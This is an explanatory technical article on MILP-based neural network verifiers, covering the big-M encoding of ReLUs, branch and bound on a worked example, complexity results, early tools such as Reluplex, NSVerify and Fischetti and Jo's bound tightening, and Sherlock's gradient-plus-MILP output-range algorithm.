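# MILP-based neural network verifiers from Sherlock and MIPVerify to Venus

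## The question these tools answer and how a MILP solver answers it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about every output a trained network can produce when its input ranges over a whole set. Testing cannot do this because any finite sample leaves infinitely many inputs unexamined. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups rewrote questions about networks as mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are optimisation problems with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some variables may take only whole-number values. They then used a commercial solver, Gurobi or CPLEX, to find the answer. Their tools included Sherlock from the University of Colorado and SRI International, MIPVerify from MIT, and Venus from Imperial College London.

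### Networks and what one can ask about them

A feed-forward network sends numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function. In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) write layer $i$ as $z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$, with weights $W_i$, biases $b_i$ and activation function $\sigma_i$. In a ReLU network, that function is $\max(x, 0)$ in every hidden layer, where $x$ is the neuron's weighted sum plus bias, called its pre-activation. The neuron is active and outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, and is inactive and outputs 0 when $x$ is negative. Verification is difficult because these states are unknown. If they were all known, the network would reduce to a single linear function of its input, and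 questions about it would be easy to answer.

Liu and colleagues state the general verification question as whether every input in a set $\mathcal{X}$ produces an output in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Two versions of this question matter for the MILP tools.

A classifier is a network that outputs one score per label and predicts the label with the highest score. It is locally robust at an image $x_0$ with true label $\lambda$ if it still predicts $\lambda$ after any change of up to $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), which introduced MIPVerify, turns this into a search for a counterexample. A counterexample is an image $x'$ whose pixels all satisfy $|x'_i - x_{0,i}| \le \varepsilon$ and $0 \le x'_i \le 1$, and for which some wrong label scores higher than $\lambda$.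 If no such image exists, the network is robust at $x_0$. The radius $\varepsilon$ bounds the $l_\infty$ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any one pixel. The guarantee is local, so a proof for one photograph of a cat covers only the images within $\varepsilon$ of that photograph.

The output-range question suits networks used as controllers. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*, the Sherlock paper by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, defines the problem as finding an interval that contains every value the network can output over a given bounded set of inputs and extends past the true minimum and maximum by at most a tolerance $\delta$ at each end. Its motivating examples are controllers that might command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits or lock a robotic arm.

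A robustness query can be answered with range queries on score differences, one for each wrong label. Each range query finds the maximum, over the allowed images, of the wrong label's score minus the true label's score. If that maximum is negative, the network never assigns that wrong label to an allowed image. The network is robust if this holds for every wrong label.

Three sets of test problems recur in this literature. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, and is much harder to classify. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, took from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, in six hidden layers of 50. According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*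 (2021), the five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, its heading and the two speeds, and the five outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier can report that a property holds, that a counterexample violates it, or that the answer is unknown. Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, and complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real.

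Incomplete verifiers use approximation to run faster. As Tjeng and colleagues describe them, they reason about a region that contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. If the region contains no forbidden outputs, the property holds. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce them. A complete verifier works with the exact set of outputs, and with enough time and exact arithmetic it would answer every query correctly. The MILP tools are complete in this sense, although their solvers use floating-point arithmetic and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints.

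### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

Weighted sums are linear already, and so are the limits on the pixels. Only the function $y = \max(x, 0)$ needs work. Suppose someone has proved that $l \le x \le u$ for every allowed input, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a binary variable $a$, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and replace the ReLU with four inequalities:

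$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u \cdot a, \qquad y \le x - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

When $a = 1$, the last inequality becomes $y \le x$. Together with $y \ge x$, this forces $y = x$, and $y \ge 0$ then requires $x \ge 0$. The third inequality becomes $y \le u$, which excludes nothing because $x$ never exceeds $u$. When $a = 0$, the third inequality becomes $y \le 0$, which together with $y \ge 0$ forces $y = 0$, and $y \ge x$ then requires $x \le 0$. The last inequality becomes $0 \le x - l$, which is true of every allowed input. At $x = 0$, both values of $a$ are allowed and give $y = 0$. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly over the interval from $l$ to $u$.

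The bounds must be valid. If an allowed input pushed $x$ above the assumed upper bound $u$, the constraint $y \le u \cdot a$ would exclude that input from the problem, and the solver might then "prove" a false property.

This construction is called the big-M encoding, after a version that uses one large constant $M$ where the inequalities above have $-l$ and $u$. Dutta and colleagues use that version, but with the value 1 marking an inactive neuron, the reverse of the convention here. Separate bounds give the solver a tighter problem than a single $M$ does.

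Some neurons need no binary variable. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active for every allowed input, and the equation $y = x$ replaces all four inequalities. If $u \le 0$, it is always inactive and $y = 0$. ReLUs of either kind are called stable. Every other ReLU is unstable and needs one binary variable.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, $p$ between 0 and 1 and $q$ between −1 and 1, and two layers of two ReLUs each, with all biases zero:

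$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-p+q), \quad g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2).$$

We call this the small network. Writing its MILP requires bounds $l$ and $u$ for each neuron, and the fastest way to get them is interval arithmetic. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the smallest value of each input with a positive weight and the largest value of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite values. The sum $p + q$ then runs from $0 - 1 = -1$ to $1 + 1 = 2$, and $-p + q$ runs from $-1 - 1 = -2$ to $0 + 1 = 1$. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1. We use these intervals to compute the bounds for the second layer.

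| Neuron | Pre-activation | Bounds from interval arithmetic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $p + q$ | [−1, 2] | unstable |
| $h_2$ | $-p + q$ | [−2, 1] | unstable |
| $g_1$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | [−1, 2] | unstable |
| $g_2$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | [0, 3] | stable, always active |

These bounds are the best possible for the first layer, as Tjeng and colleagues note, because the inputs vary independently. In the second layer they are wider than necessary, because interval arithmetic ignores that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both depend on $p$ and $q$. A pre-activation of 3 at $g_2$ would need $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$ at once, but $h_1$ reaches 2 only at $p = 1, q = 1$, where $h_2$ is 0. The bounds remain valid, but in a deep network the slack grows from layer to layer.

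The MILP can now be written out in full:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&0 \le p \le 1, \qquad -1 \le q \le 1,\\
&h_1 \ge 0, \quad h_1 \ge p+q, \quad h_1 \le 2a_1, \quad h_1 \le p+q+(1-a_1),\\
&h_2 \ge 0, \quad h_2 \ge -p+q, \quad h_2 \le a_2, \quad h_2 \le -p+q+2(1-a_2),\\
&g_1 \ge 0, \quad g_1 \ge h_1-h_2, \quad g_1 \le 2a_3, \quad g_1 \le h_1-h_2+(1-a_3),\\
&g_2 = h_1+h_2, \qquad a_1, a_2, a_3 \in \{0,1\}.
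\end{aligned}
$$

There are four ReLUs but only three binary variables, because $g_2$ is stable. The last step is to choose an objective. Maximising $g_2$ gives the top of its output range.

### Branch and bound

Three binary variables have eight combinations of values, and fixing any one combination turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program (LP), which solvers handle quickly. Solving all eight LPs would work here, but 300 binary variables have 2^300 combinations, far too many to try. Solvers use branch and bound instead. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, credit the method to Land and Doig and describe it as the core of every modern MILP solver.

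It starts by relaxing the problem: each binary variable may take any value from 0 to 1. For a single unstable ReLU, the relaxed constraints allow every output between the true $\max(x,0)$ and the straight line

$$y = \frac{u(x-l)}{u-l},$$

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The LP relaxation of the small network has a maximum of 8/3 for $g_2$, at $p = 1, q = 1$. There $h_1$ has its correct value of 2, but the solver has set $a_2$ to 2/3 and with it $h_2$ to 2/3, when the real neuron would output 0. So 8/3 is not a value the network can produce. It is still a valid upper bound, because relaxing the constraints adds solutions and removes none.

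The solver then branches on a variable with a fractional value, here $a_2$, by making two subproblems, one with $a_2 = 0$ and one with $a_2 = 1$.

With $a_2 = 0$, $h_2$ is 0 and the LP has a maximum of 2, again at $p = 1, q = 1$. This time all the binary variables are whole numbers, so the solution matches what the network actually computes at that input. The solver records 2 as the best value found so far and closes the branch.

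With $a_2 = 1$, the neuron $h_2$ must equal $-p + q$, and the LP gives 7/3 at $p = 0, q = 1$, with $a_1 = 2/3$. Since 7/3 exceeds 2, the best value found so far, this branch could still contain a better solution, so the solver splits again on $a_1$. Setting $a_1 = 0$ leaves only the point $p = 0, q = 0$, where $g_2 = 0$. Setting $a_1 = 1$ gives $g_2 = (p+q) + (-p+q) = 2q$, which is at most 2. Neither branch can improve on 2, so the solver discards both. No open branches remain, so the maximum of $g_2$ is exactly 2. The search took five LPs and did not branch on $a_3$.

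Dey et al. and Dutta et al. both list three ways a branch can end: its LP has no solution, its LP solution is already whole-numbered, or its LP bound is no better than the best solution found elsewhere. Finding a strong solution early, through luck or good heuristics, lets the solver discard more of the tree in the third way. Solvers also add cuts, which are extra linear constraints that remove fractional solutions such as $a_2 = 2/3$ but keep every whole-numbered one that matters. Branch and bound with cuts is called branch and cut.

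A solver can answer a yes-or-no question sooner. Suppose the safety requirement is that $g_2$ stays below 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3 and the first relaxation gives 8/3, so an incomplete verifier that stopped at either would have to return "unknown". After one split, the upper bounds on the two branches are 2 and 7/3. Both are below 2.5, so the proof is complete after three LPs.

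Verifiers still split on ReLU states, although the tools that left this to a MILP solver have fallen out of use. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes such splitting as the basis of most modern verifiers. The main change is in how verifiers compute bounds. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), most now avoid slow LPs and use faster methods that propagate bounds through the network layer by layer.

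### How bad the search can get

With $k$ unstable ReLUs there are $2^k$ combinations of states, and in the worst case a solver may have to visit a large share of them. Katz and colleagues wrote that this worst case occurs in practice when a solver enumerates the combinations naively.

They also stated that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is one of thousands of problems of which either all or none can be solved efficiently. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. In one half of their argument, they guess the state of every ReLU and then check the guess with a linear program, which is close to how the MILP tools work. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Stable ReLUs need no guess, so a large network with few unstable ReLUs can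 be easier to verify than a small one with many.

The other half shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula built from three-part "or" clauses. A single ReLU can compute such a clause. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the network adds up these clause values, its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. It is harder to force real-valued inputs to behave like 0 and 1, and the earlier proofs made mistakes in this step. Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is still this hard for networks with only one hidden layer and one output.

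A stronger result, which depends on no unproved hypothesis, holds for branch and bound itself. Dey and colleagues describe integer programs, due to Jeroslow and to Chvátal, for which every search tree that splits on one variable at a time is exponentially large, regardless of the order of the variables. These programs do not come from neural networks, so the theorem shows that a MILP solver's search can grow exponentially, but not how often this happens in verification.

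It is also a theorem about only one method, and nobody has proved that every verification algorithm must take exponential time. One common reason to expect this was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT requires time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found. This probably has no practical effect on MILP verifiers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm gives no new result for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He also wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he expects it never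 to beat existing SAT solvers in practice. Whether P equals NP, and so whether a polynomial-time verifier could exist, was still open in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

### What a timeout leaves unknown

Some searches would take too long to finish, so experimenters set a time limit for each query. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries, though it will resolve more if given longer.

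A search stopped early can still answer some questions. After three LPs on the small network, the solver has found a real input with $g_2 = 2$ and proved that no input gives a value above 7/3. This shows that $g_2$ can reach 1.9 and cannot reach 2.5, but leaves open whether it can reach 2.2. It cannot, but the solver has not yet proved this.

For a classifier, the usual summary figure is the adversarial error, which is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation, including no perturbation. If the verifier times out on some images, this error is known only as a range. For example, if a verifier finds counterexamples for 4 images out of 100, proves robustness for 93 and runs out of time on 3, the adversarial error on those 100 images is between 4% and 7%.

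## The first tools, which gave the solver the whole network at once

The earliest MILP verifiers encoded the whole network as one program and passed it to Gurobi or CPLEX. Three groups published such tools in 2017, within months of Reluplex, a rival built on a different principle. The three tools used nearly the same encoding but differed in the question they put to the solver, the way they set the constant M, and how much they helped the search.

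### Reluplex, and a poor first result for MILP

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues released in February 2017, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. An SMT solver searches through true-or-false choices and calls a specialised procedure to check whether the choices are consistent. In Reluplex, that procedure handles linear arithmetic. The name combines ReLU with simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs.

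Reluplex stores two variables for each ReLU, its pre-activation and its output, and at first allows values that violate the ReLU function. It repairs any violated linear constraints, then picks a ReLU whose values are still inconsistent and changes one of them. That change may violate another linear constraint, so the repairs start again. Reluplex splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the bounds enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

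Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Checking another property, about distant, slow intruders, took about 110 hours of computing across 45 networks, and four runs timed out.

They also tried Gurobi on two of the networks, with eight simple queries that all had a solution and a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved three in about a second and timed out on the other five. They found from its logs that it was fast when it did not need to split cases and never finished when it did. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

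Later developers compared the speed of their tools with that of Reluplex. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster on the ACAS Xu networks, its successor Neurify was 5,000 times faster, and MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster at finding the nearest adversarial example. Researchers still build on the algorithm, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

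### One constant for every neuron

In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), Lomuscio and Maganti of Imperial College London asked whether any input from a given set can produce an output in another given set, where linear constraints describe both sets. They used a single constant M for all neurons, specified only as "sufficiently large", and used Gurobi 7.0 for the search. In the basic version the objective is 0, so any solution that satisfies the constraints shows that such an input exists.

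Lomuscio and Maganti's one refinement dealt with rounding errors, which can make a reachable output look unreachable and so make an unsafe network look safe. They let each neuron's value differ slightly from its weighted sum, used Gurobi to minimise the total of these differences, and capped the total at $10^{-6}$, or $10^{-4}$ for problems with binary inputs.

Their main example was a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Gurobi found no violation in three of four queries. In the fourth, it took less than a second to find a state near the left end of the track in which the controller did not prefer pushing right by the required margin. Queries on other control networks were mostly as quick, but one with 192 binary variables, for a two-jointed pendulum, took 47 seconds.

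Lomuscio and Maganti wrote that they could easily handle more than 500 ReLUs, compared with the 300 in Katz and colleagues' Gurobi test. The comparison overstates the strength of their encoding. Their 500-ReLU network was a text classifier with one hidden layer, and they fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs. They also looked for an output they already knew was reachable, so Gurobi only had to find one solution and did not have to prove that none existed.

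Their MNIST run has the same weakness, and it also covered only the last two layers of a convolutional network, in which 4,608 features feed 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. A set of features that satisfies the constraints therefore might not come from any image. The paper's table gives the time as 8.54 seconds, but its text gives "just over 2 secs".

The successor, NSVerify, kept the encoding and extended it to check behaviour over several time steps. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, pointed out that a controller's output changes its environment, which then supplies its next input. To check $n$ steps, NSVerify combines $n$ copies of the network and $n$ copies of a model of the environment into one MILP, which Gurobi 7.5.1 solves. The environment model must also be piecewise linear, so for a swinging pendulum the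 researchers trained small ReLU networks to approximate sine and cosine. A proof about this model applies to the real pendulum only as far as the approximation is accurate.

Each step added about 246 binary variables. The solve time grew from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight. In a single-step test, NSVerify found a state in which the pendulum leans left and the controller lets it speed up past a set limit, but no such state in the mirror-image query on the right. (The starting angle they report, −0.049, is outside the range they say they searched, −π/8 to −π/16, so one of the two must be a misprint.)

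NSVerify also used one fixed M, chosen to exceed any pre-activation the network could produce. Liu and colleagues stress that its answers are sound and complete only if M is that large. Picking a huge M is safe but slows the search.

### What a large M costs

The small network from the worked example shows why. Give all four of its neurons the constant $M = 100$. Once the solver relaxes the binary variables, the constraints let a ReLU with pre-activation $x$ output anything up to

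$$y = \frac{x + M}{2}.$$

At $p = 1, q = 1$ the neuron $h_2$ has a pre-activation of 0 and should output 0, but the relaxation allows 50. The relaxed maximum of $g_2$ is now 100, compared with 8/3 with separate bounds. The encoding also needs a fourth binary variable, because $g_2$ cannot be shown to be stable without bounds.

Proving that $g_2$ stays below 2.5 took three LPs with separate bounds. With $M = 100$, the solver cannot close any branch where $g_2$ is active until it has fixed the states of both $h_1$ and $h_2$. In a network with hundreds of unstable ReLUs, a relaxation this weak lets the solver discard almost no branches early, so branch and bound tends towards trying every combination of ReLU states.

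A compromise is to give each neuron its own constant, $M_i = \max(-l_i, u_i)$, which lowers the relaxed maximum to 3. This is still worse than 8/3 because one constant has to cover both ends of the interval. For $h_2$, whose bounds are −2 and 1, the constant is 2, twice what the upper end needs. *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019), which embeds networks in larger optimisation problems, likewise concludes that the encoding's efficiency depends on how tight these values are.

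### Bounds computed neuron by neuron

At the fortiss institute in Munich, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, computed a constant for each neuron by interval arithmetic and dropped the binary variables of stable ReLUs. They used CPLEX 12.7, IBM's commercial solver, and gave it several kinds of help:

- For each neuron, a small MILP covering only the two layers before it produced a tighter bound than interval arithmetic. These small problems are independent within a layer and can run in parallel.
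- CPLEX branched first on neurons in early layers, since their states affect everything after them.
- For the hardest question, a simpler MILP first found one valid solution, and the main search started from there.

That hardest question was a network's "maximum resilience", the smallest total pixel change that could unsettle the classification of at least one input the network classifies confidently. Cheng and colleagues treated both the image and the perturbation as unknowns, so the MILP contains two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input. They solved it in under two seconds for networks with 15 hidden neurons. For networks with 70, trained to drive in simulated highway traffic, it took between 86 and 2,247 seconds with the search split 360 ways, and some of these runs were feasible only because they considered only inputs classified with very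 high confidence.

For MNIST they went back to fixed images, reduced to 24 × 24 pixels, and used two networks with 100 and 200 hidden neurons. They ran 20 queries with perturbation limits from 0.025 to 0.1, a time limit of one hour, and 12 threads on a 16-processor cloud machine. With $M = 10^4$ everywhere, 8 queries timed out, compared with 7 when they used interval bounds. Adding the small MILPs and the branching priorities reduced the timeouts to 2, both on the larger network.

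Interval arithmetic alone made little difference, and several queries became slower with it. One reason may be that MILP solvers already propagate input bounds through the constraints before searching, so CPLEX could have replaced many of the 10,000s with smaller numbers by itself. The two-layer MILPs provided information that such propagation misses, but they slowed easy queries. One query took 0.3 seconds with interval bounds and 328 seconds with the extra preparation.

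These results can't be read as adversarial error at a radius ε. Cheng and colleagues define the size of a perturbation as the sum of all pixel changes, but where they report the MNIST results, they do not say whether the limits use that measure or the largest single change. They also counted a violation only when at least two other digits scored as high as the correct one.

On the 200-neuron network, many queries ran faster as the number of threads rose to 32, but using 64 gave no further speedup.

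Fischetti and Jo (2017), who came from mathematical optimisation at Padua and Montreal, took bound computation further in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*. A journal version, *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization*, followed in 2018. They also used CPLEX 12.7. They split each pre-activation into a positive part $x$ and a negative part $s$, so that the weighted sum plus bias equals $x - s$, and added two "indicator constraints", which set $x$ to 0 if the neuron is inactive and $s$ to 0 if it is active. CPLEX accepts indicator constraints directly and chooses the big-M constants itself, so they did not write the big-M inequalities themselves.

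Fischetti and Jo found the constants CPLEX chose rather inaccurate, so they calculated better ones. Working forward from the first layer, they took one neuron at a time, deleted the other neurons in its layer and all later layers, and solved two MILPs, one to maximise $x$ and one to maximise $s$, with a five-minute limit on each. If the time ran out, they used the best upper bound CPLEX had proved, which is still valid. Cheng and colleagues had accepted bounds only from small MILPs solved to optimality.

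Since pixels could take any value from 0 to 1, the bounds held for every image. Fischetti and Jo computed them once per network and saved them in a file.

They instead took an MNIST digit $d$ and looked for the closest image, measured by total pixel change, that the network would classify as $d + 5$ (modulo 10) with a score at least 20% above every other digit's. CPLEX therefore had to find a counterexample and prove that no closer one existed. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. The table gives their results for 100 runs per network on a four-core notebook, with a limit of 300 seconds.

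| Hidden neurons per layer | Solved, CPLEX's own bounds | Solved, tightened bounds | Mean time, CPLEX's own bounds | Mean time, tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

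The times count a timeout as 300 seconds and exclude the time spent computing the bounds. Even so, this is the clearest evidence from 2017 that bounds determine whether a MILP verifier works, because only the bounds differed between the two sets of runs. The networks also had to be small. The largest in the table has 70 hidden neurons, and Fischetti and Jo report that a network with layers of 50, 50, 50, 20, 8 and 8 took an hour or more.

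### The first comparisons on common problems

Each group had tested its own tool on its own networks. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran the methods on the same problems, each on a single processor core with a two-hour limit. The methods included Reluplex and Planet, an SMT-based verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers that assigns ReLU states one after another and uses an LP relaxation to discard assignments that cannot work. No MILP tool was publicly available at the time, so they wrote their own on top of Gurobi. It used separate bounds $l$ and $u$, which they computed layer by layer with Planet's relaxation.

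On 500 properties of a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, most methods finished within about 10 seconds. The 188 ACAS Xu properties were harder. Reluplex solved 79% of them, more than any other existing method, including the MILP encoding. Bunel and colleagues' own branch-and-bound program solved 98% with a one-hour limit. It split the range of the inputs instead of ReLU states, and recomputed every bound after each split. Each subproblem therefore took 1.8 seconds, against 0.017 for the MILP encoding, but the program needed far fewer of them. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which favours this kind of splitting. In a 2019 extension, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues reported a branching strategy that also works on convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods often failed.

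They also varied the MILP encoding. On ACAS Xu, verification was much slower with interval bounds than with LP bounds, and slower with a single $M_i$ per neuron than with separate $l$ and $u$, as one would expect from the small network.

On the collision network, some versions had a different fault and returned false counterexamples. Solvers accept a binary variable that is slightly off a whole number. Suppose the tolerance is 0.00001 and M is 10,000. The constraint $y \le M \cdot a$ then lets a supposedly inactive neuron output 0.1. Bunel and colleagues found such errors when they asked Gurobi for any solution with an output of zero or below. Gurobi stopped at exactly zero, where a tiny error changes the answer. They got all 500 properties right only when they had Gurobi minimise the output and stop at a clearly negative value. Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding and NSVerify both combine a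 large M with the first, error-prone kind of query. A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the input through the network.

The tools' ranking depended on the problems. Akintunde and colleagues compared five tools on 81 networks that Bunel's group had built from two identical halves. Each network subtracts one half's output from the other's and adds a positive constant, so its output is always that constant. Proving that the output is positive is hard for a verifier that bounds the two halves separately. Within two hours per network, Bunel's MILP program proved 56 of the 81, Planet 52, NSVerify 51 and Reluplex 43. Bunel's branch-and-bound program, which had been far ahead on ACAS Xu, proved 24.

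Tjeng and colleagues used MIPVerify to measure how many MNIST images a network classifies robustly at a given radius, which neither comparison did. They also switched off MIPVerify's parts one at a time, which indirectly tested the simpler designs of 2017.

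## Sherlock: output ranges from gradient search and MILP queries

Fischetti and Jo made their MILPs easier to solve by computing better bounds. Branch-and-bound search also needs a good solution early on, which Sherlock supplies. MILP solvers search for such solutions with general-purpose heuristics. Dutta and colleagues find them more directly by following the network's gradient uphill. A ReLU network has a gradient at almost every input, and following it takes little computation.

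Sherlock computes the range of one output at a time, to within the tolerance δ at each end. The user describes the allowed inputs with linear constraints. Sherlock finds the upper end as described below, and the lower end the same way with the signs reversed.

### A climb, then a query

Write $F(x)$ for the network's output at input $x$. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Pick any allowed input $x$ and compute $F(x)$.
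2. Climb from $x$ to a higher output with a series of LPs. Call the value at the top $\hat u$.
3. Set a target slightly above it, $u = \hat u + \delta$.
4. Have Gurobi search for any allowed input with $F(x) \ge u$.
5. If Gurobi finds one, go back to step 2 and climb from there. If it proves that none exists, stop and return $u$.

For the climb, Sherlock fixes the ReLU states, which makes the network linear. It writes one inequality per neuron, keeping the pre-activation at or above zero if the neuron is active at $x$ and at or below zero if it is not. These inequalities define the region around $x$ with the same active ReLUs. Sherlock then solves an ordinary LP to find the highest output in that region.

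The LP's objective comes from the gradient at $x$. Sherlock computes this gradient by setting the rows of inactive neurons to zero in the layers' weight matrices and then multiplying the matrices together, which adds little computation beyond evaluating the network.

The best point usually lies on the region's border with another region. In the 2018 version, Sherlock moves the point slightly at random so that the next gradient differs from the last. The climb ends when the gains or the steps become too small, or after a fixed number of steps.

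For step 4, Sherlock uses the big-M encoding with a single constant for the whole network. In the 2017 version, M was a very large number standing in for infinity, though Dutta and colleagues mention that one can estimate it quickly from the weights. In 2018 they set it by interval analysis. Either way, the relaxation has the same weakness as any encoding with a single M. The 2018 version also uses Gurobi's ability to keep its search tree, so a query with a higher target can continue the earlier search.

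### Why the result is within δ of the maximum

Let $u^*$ be the true maximum and $u_0$ the output at the first sampled input. The theorem states that Sherlock always stops, and that its result satisfies

$$u^* \le u \le u^* + \delta.$$

The first inequality holds because Sherlock stops only when Gurobi has proved that no allowed input reaches $u$, so the largest possible output, $u^*$, is below $u$. For the second, the last climb ended at a real input whose output was $\hat u = u - \delta$. No real output exceeds $u^*$, so $u - \delta \le u^*$.

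It remains to show that the algorithm stops. Every successful query produces an input whose output is at least δ above the best one before it, and climbing never lowers the output. After $k$ successful queries the output is at least $u_0 + k\delta$. It can't exceed $u^*$, so $k$ is at most $(u^* - u_0)/\delta$. Dutta and colleagues bound the number of rounds by

$$\left\lceil \frac{u^* - u_0}{\delta} \right\rceil,$$

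which is that quotient rounded up. Strictly, this is one too few when the division comes out even, because the final, unsuccessful query needs a round too. A search that happens to start at the maximum has a quotient of 0 and still needs one query.

The proof requires only that the gradient search never lower the output value and that Gurobi give a definite answer to every query. A bad search can therefore slow the analysis but cannot make the result wrong. The theorem does not limit how long a query can take, and the last query always requires a proof that no solution exists, which is the hard case for a MILP solver.

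### The algorithm on the small network

This example uses the first layer of the small network, with $p$ between 0 and 1, $q$ between −1 and 1, output $y = h_1 - h_2$, and δ = 0.1.

Suppose the first sample is $p = 0.5, q = 0$. The pre-activations are 0.5 for $h_1$ and −0.5 for $h_2$, so only $h_1$ is active and $y = p + q$. The LP maximises $p + q$ subject to $p + q \ge 0$, $-p + q \le 0$ and the input limits. Its solution is $p = 1, q = 1$, where $y = 2$, so a single climb reaches the maximum. Sherlock then sets the target to 2.1. No input reaches this target, because $h_1$ never exceeds 2 and $h_2$ is never negative. Gurobi proves this, and Sherlock returns 2.1.

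Now suppose the first sample is $p = 0, q = -0.5$. Both pre-activations are −0.5, so both neurons are inactive and $y$ is 0 throughout the region. The gradient is zero, so a purely gradient-based search would stop there and return a maximum of 0.

The MILP query, with a target of 0.1, lets the search continue. Gurobi might return $p = 0.3, q = 0$, where $y = 0.3$. Only $h_1$ is active there, so the next climb ends at $p = 1, q = 1$ as before. Gurobi could also return a point where both neurons are active. In that region $y = 2p$, and the LP again leads to $p = 1, q = 1$. The second query, with a target of 2.1, finds no solution, so the search ends after two of the 20 rounds the formula allows.

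The tolerance matters if the user only wants a yes or no. Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 2.05. Sherlock has found an input with output 2 and proved that nothing reaches 2.1, which leaves the requirement undecided even though it holds. Liu and colleagues' implementation of Sherlock returns "unknown" in such cases. They also point out that a single feasibility query takes less computation than finding the output range when there is only one requirement to check.

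### The 2017 experiments

Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, began with random networks. For each architecture they generated 100 networks, set each weight to zero with a fixed probability, and drew the others evenly from −1 to 1. Every input ranged from −1 to 1. They allowed 20 minutes per network on a 23-core workstation, with δ at 0.001. Reluplex does not compute ranges, so they queried it repeatedly on ever smaller intervals until it had narrowed the range to within 0.01. These are the numbers of networks solved, out of 100, for two of the architectures:

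| Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Non-zero weights | Sherlock | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 20% | 100 | 7 |
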